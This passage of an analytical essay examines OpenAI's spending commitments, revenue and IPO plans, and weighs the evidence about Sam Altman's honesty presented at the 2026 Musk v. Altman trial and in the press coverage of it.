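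The spending plan has also changed. OpenAI gave investors a computing target of about $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) reports that by December its commitments through 2030 came to $750 billion. Over the five years from 2026 to 2030, that averages $150 billion a year, not far below the $175 billion a year in the original $1.4 trillion plan, which covered more years.

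Nvidia had signed a letter of intent, which usually isn't binding, to invest $100 billion in OpenAI. In early 2026 it took a $30 billion stake instead, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, reportedly told colleagues that the company wouldn't be ready to list its shares in 2026, partly because of the risks from its spending commitments, and that she wasn't yet sure it needed to spend so much on servers. The report, from The Information as quoted by Where's Your Ed At, relies on one unnamed person who had spoken to her. If the account is accurate, a senior executive inside OpenAI had a similar worry to Lopatto's.

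Altman had also been dismissive about a listing. When Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing to go public in 2026 or 2027 at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, he told Gerstner, "I don't know why people write these reports." He said OpenAI had no date in mind and its board had made no decision. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork to go public, as *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic* reported. Altman's statement may have been literally true when he made it, but the filing fit the timeline in the report he had dismissed.

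The listing then slipped. Advisers told Altman that he could go public sooner at a lower price or wait until 2027 for $1 trillion, and he called anything less a "nonstarter," according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*. By December 2026 OpenAI was aiming for the first half of 2027. A year after Altman offered to find Gerstner a buyer, the company was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, with about $11 billion secured, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*. One financial adviser said that none of their wealthy clients were interested.

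Investors were also unhappy with OpenAI's figures for annualized revenue, which project a full year's sales from recent ones. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) that OpenAI put the figure at about $50 billion in October 2026, about $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. The figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November, 20 percent lower than the company had hoped, Landymore reported in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). A spokesman replied that advertising was growing rapidly and that the industry was still in the "very early stages" of realizing the technology's economic potential.

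In an early December memo, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made revenue the company's "north star" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*). OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. To reach the second figure, it would have to sustain roughly twice November's sales pace throughout 2027. Even then, the original plan implies average spending of $175 billion a year, about 1.7 times that revenue.

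## Altman's honesty in the Musk v. Altman trial

Musk sued Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of turning an organization he had funded as a charity into a business that enriched its leaders. Two claims reached the jury: breach of charitable trust (using a charity's assets against its purpose) and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that rightly belongs to someone else). Musk wanted the defendants to give up as much as $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*. He also asked the court to unwind the for-profit company and remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs.

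A court could rule on both claims without deciding whether Altman is generally honest. But two weeks into the testimony, Bloomberg Law had seen no "smoking-gun document," and the trial had become a fight over character. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said of Altman in his closing argument, "If you don't believe him, they cannot win," The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported.

### The New Yorker profile

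Farrow and Marantz spent 18 months on their profile of Altman and interviewed more than 100 people. The New Yorker published it on April 6, 2026, three weeks before jury selection. They mainly accuse Altman of telling people whatever will please them, with little concern for the consequences of deceiving them. One source called him "unconstrained by the truth."

The Verge's short post about the profile, probably by Lopatto, uses a version of that phrase in its headline, *Sam Altman is "unconstrained by truth"*. The post describes an "alleged pattern of deceit" and notes that the magazine found no evidence for several uglier rumors about Altman. It recommends the profile but adds no reporting, so it isn't separate evidence against him.

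Farrow described one of Altman's disputed statements in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, an episode of The Verge's Decoder podcast. After OpenAI rehired Altman in 2023, the law firm WilmerHale investigated the firing and gave its findings orally, with no written report. The reporters asked Altman whether anyone had heard the findings besides the two board members who oversaw the investigation. Altman said he believed that everyone who joined the board afterward had. A person with direct knowledge told the reporters this was a lie. Farrow concluded that the statement was untrue but allowed that Altman might have been misinformed. Much of the evidence about Altman similarly leaves open whether he knew a statement was false, which is harder to show than that it was false.

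In response to the criticism, Altman told Farrow that he had a tendency to please people and avoid conflict, which had caused him problems, especially early in his career, and that he had at least partly moved past it. Sue Yoon, a former board member, thought he could convince himself that his shifting sales pitches were true. If she is right, Altman may often be sincere, but that doesn't help people who rely on his promises.

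Marcus wrote in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* that the profile vindicated his warnings and made the case against Altman "significantly more strongly." He had been making that case for years, so his agreement matters less than the notes, memos and named sources in the profile. When Molo tried to raise the profile at the trial, the judge quickly stopped him, according to Tech Brew, so the jury had to rely on witnesses and documents.

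### Why Lopatto believed Altman's testimony

Altman testified on May 12. In her report that day, Lopatto called him untrustworthy but found his testimony credible, because documents from the time of the events he described mostly supported it.

Altman testified that OpenAI's founders thought no single person should control AGI, and that Musk wanted that control. Lopatto pointed to a 2017 email in which Altman opposed letting one person control AGI. He wrote it about seven years before the lawsuit, so he didn't invent the principle for the jury. *Musk v. Altman proved that AI is led by the wrong people* (Field, 2026) reports that his co-founders Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, also warned that one proposed deal could give Musk an "AI dictatorship."

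The email is weaker evidence of Altman's motives, because a person can sincerely object to a rival's control while wanting control too. In the email, Brockman and Sutskever warned about Musk, but they also told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgment and asked whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation."

Altman also testified that Musk "did try to kill" OpenAI, partly by hiring away its staff. Lopatto cited text messages from 2018 about recruiting OpenAI's leaders, and later wrote that the targets included Altman, whom Musk wanted for a "world-class AI lab." The messages are good evidence that Musk tried to recruit from OpenAI, but "kill" is Altman's interpretation. Musk had repeatedly said that OpenAI wouldn't succeed, so he may have been trying to hire its staff without caring much whether it survived.

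Lopatto's third group of documents showed that Musk had known what OpenAI was doing. Much of his information came from Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI board member and the mother of four of his children. As he was leaving, she asked whether he would "prefer I stay close and friendly to OpenAI to keep info flowing." OpenAI had also sent Musk a four-page term sheet. This is the strongest part of Lopatto's argument because it doesn't depend on what Altman said or why. The documents make it hard to believe that Musk learned of the for-profit plans only recently.

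But Musk could have known about the plans without hearing the founders' real intentions. Brockman wrote in his diary that if OpenAI made the change without Musk, Musk could "correctly" claim that "we weren't honest with him." Although Brockman was describing something that might happen rather than confessing to past dishonesty, he wrote it privately at the time, so by Lopatto's standard the entry deserves as much weight as the documents that helped Altman.

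### Lopatto's criticism of the cross-examination

Lopatto also criticized Molo's questioning of Altman. Molo began by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" and then asked several versions of the same question, according to the Daily Journal. Altman said he believed he was. Asked whether he always told the truth, he replied, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not," Ruwitch reported. Asked whether business associates had called him a liar, he said, "I have heard people say that."

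These answers sound bad in a headline, but almost anyone would have to give them under oath. Even an honest witness has told some lies, and any witness, honest or not, can say he is trustworthy. Molo needed to identify a false statement and show that Altman knew it was false. Some of the documents he turned to were poorly chosen, such as the 2018 term sheet, which predated the terms he asked about.

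Lopatto also objected to a comparison between OpenAI's fundraising and that of Stanford University, a nonprofit that raises large sums. The comparison was relevant because Altman had testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money, but it isn't a good one. Stanford has generations of alumni to ask for gifts, while OpenAI fell far short of its fundraising goal in 2018 and has since raised much more than any university could expect from donors. However, OpenAI's need for money doesn't settle who should have profited from the new structure, which was the subject of Musk's unjust enrichment claim.

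### The witnesses for and against Altman

Molo's more damaging material came from Altman's former colleagues. He cited eight people, including Musk, who said Altman had misled or lied to others. Four of them were Sutskever, former technology chief Mira Murati, and former board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. When Molo asked whether he agreed with those four, Altman said he wasn't aware of what they had said but didn't agree, according to The Mendocino Voice. That answer is weak because he was rejecting testimony he said he didn't know.

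Murati made the most specific accusation. She testified that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had approved skipping a safety review for one of its models. Even if her account is accurate, it doesn't prove that he lied, because he could have misunderstood the lawyers. When asked whether she had thought Altman was honest by the autumn of 2023, Murati paused for a long time, then answered, "Not always."

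Toner testified that the board dismissed Altman because of "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, Click2Houston (2026) reported. Sutskever confirmed in testimony that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying," although he later regretted his part in the dismissal. His regret doesn't necessarily mean he thought the accusation was false, since he may have regretted only what it led to.

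The eight accusers' judgments are also not all independent, because some of them shared evidence. Murati supplied some of the messages that led to Altman's dismissal, and Sutskever sent his memos to other board members. According to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of the New Yorker profile, Toner and McCauley took the memos as confirmation of concerns they already had.

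Altman had defenders too. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that he felt Altman had been honest with him in all their direct dealings, The Standard reported. Bret Taylor, the chairman, said that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest and had sent the board a note describing them. Both men hold positions at OpenAI, and Taylor joined the board only after Altman's return. Murati and Achiam may both be right, since Altman may have been honest with him and not with her. The New Yorker's main charge is that Altman tells different people different things.

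OpenAI's lead lawyer told reporters that Musk's team had resorted to "character assassination" instead of proving its claims. Altman's lawyers also accused Molo in a brief of presenting "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations." These objections fairly describe the questions about whether Altman had ever lied and some of the criticism from his earlier jobs, but they don't address Murati's sworn testimony about a particular conversation.

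### Altman's stake in OpenAI

Molo also challenged a statement Altman made to the Senate in 2023. When Senator John Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money, Altman said no, he was paid enough for health insurance, and "I have no equity in OpenAI," as AIChief recounts. In court, Altman confirmed that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, which he used to run, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

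Altman has repeatedly said that he holds no direct stake in OpenAI. If "equity" means shares in his own name, his answer to Kennedy was true. But Kennedy was asking about money, and a complete answer would have mentioned the fund. Altman could also benefit from OpenAI's growth through his stakes in companies that do business with it, including the payments company Stripe, the chip startup Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. The Standard reported that trial documents put his investments in such companies in the billions of dollars.

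Altman's Senate answer was misleading, but the evidence doesn't show that he intended to mislead. He may not have thought of a small stake in a fund as equity. He also told jurors that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million when it started and gave early employees equity interests worth several times that. Those gifts make it harder to argue that he set out to get rich from OpenAI, though he could still have acquired conflicts of interest later. Tech Brew reported that allegations discussed at the trial had prompted a House Oversight Committee investigation, and that Republican attorneys general wanted the Securities and Exchange Commission to review his investments.

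### Closing arguments and the "lying snake" problem

In her May 14 report on the closing arguments, Lopatto was just as critical of others in the courtroom. Molo stumbled over his words, called Brockman "Greg Altman" and said that Musk wasn't asking for money, which the judge had to correct. Lopatto thought he showed that the jury had heard from many liars but "offered little evidence for Musk's actual legal claims." OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy simply put the documents in chronological order and, in Lopatto's view, didn't waste time pretending that anyone in the case was especially reliable.

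Lopatto judged Murati "no better" than Altman, because Murati had helped the board remove him and then told him what the board was doing. Lopatto also described Musk losing his temper at OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt after claiming he didn't lose his temper. Her main conclusion was that Musk "sucks at AI," and she ended by writing that "all these fucking liars deserve each other."

Lopatto also wrote that the trial "was meant to punish Altman and arguably already has." Musk's demands fit that view, since he asked the court to remove Altman and to send the money to the nonprofit rather than to himself. But a donor who sincerely wanted to restore a charity could make the same demands. Musk also had a business reason to want OpenAI weakened, because he runs a competitor. None of these motives affects whether OpenAI broke its promises, and Lopatto's point about the lack of evidence is more useful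 for answering that question.

On May 12, Lopatto sided with Altman on most of the disputed history, despite her low opinion of him. Readers could take insults such as "lying snake" as a sign that she had made up her mind before weighing the evidence, but if she had, she would have found a reason to reject his testimony.

Lopatto's insults hide differences that her readers need. Zilis didn't tell her fellow board members that Musk was the father of her children. Murati concealed her role in a boardroom fight. Altman, if Murati is right, gave a colleague false information about a safety review. Calling them all liars doesn't help readers decide what to trust each of them about. The word also implies that the speaker knew a statement was false, which is the hardest part to prove. Readers will learn more about Altman from her use of the documents than from the insults.

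### The verdict and the appeal

On May 18, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations. The verdict form shows that jurors answered only the questions about timing and did not decide the allegations themselves, according to the technology news site The Decoder (2026).

The jury therefore didn't decide whether Altman was honest or whether OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves unfairly. Molo was wrong when he warned that OpenAI couldn't win unless jurors believed Altman, because the case depended on what Musk knew and when. The records Lopatto cited to show that Musk was informed were also relevant to that question. The verdict undermines the idea that Musk was uninformed until shortly before he sued, but it doesn't resolve Murati's accusation or the dispute over the Senate answer.

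Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality." He wrote that Altman and Brockman had plainly stolen a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!" The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that he said he would take the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He is right that the jury never ruled on the substance. But a claim filed too late fails even if it might otherwise have succeeded, so he would need to show that the court handled the deadline wrongly. According to Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, law professor Shubha Ghosh thought successful grounds for appeal were rare in such cases because the rule is usually clear.

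Musk's AI company, xAI, filed a notice of appeal to the same court in July 2026, but in a different lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of taking trade secrets, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. That lawsuit's outcome won't settle whether Altman kept his promises to Musk.

### How others interpreted the trial

Lopatto's colleague Hayden Field judged the witnesses similarly but thought the problem mattered more. Field wrote that "almost nobody in this saga seems worth trusting" and asked why such people controlled an industry that was about to upend everyone's lives. Axios wrote in *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) that the trial had strengthened a public fear that money, power and rivalry drive the people building AI. Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia, focused more on the industry's structure, telling The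 Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that for-profit companies, rather than a government-led effort, were developing a hugely important technology.

Field's conclusion about the industry goes further than the evidence. The witnesses came mostly from one company and one long feud, and each side's lawyers chose the messages that would most embarrass the other. A trial like this can't show how honest people are at companies that weren't sued. Her argument for outside oversight is stronger, because it requires only that the public can't easily tell which executives are liars.

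Field also found a 2015 email exchange in which Altman asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to sign a letter that Altman and Musk were drafting. The letter called for a new federal agency for AI safety. Nadella replied that executives should ask for research funding instead of oversight, and Altman promptly agreed and promised to change the letter. The exchange doesn't show whether Nadella had persuaded Altman or Altman was telling him what he wanted to hear.
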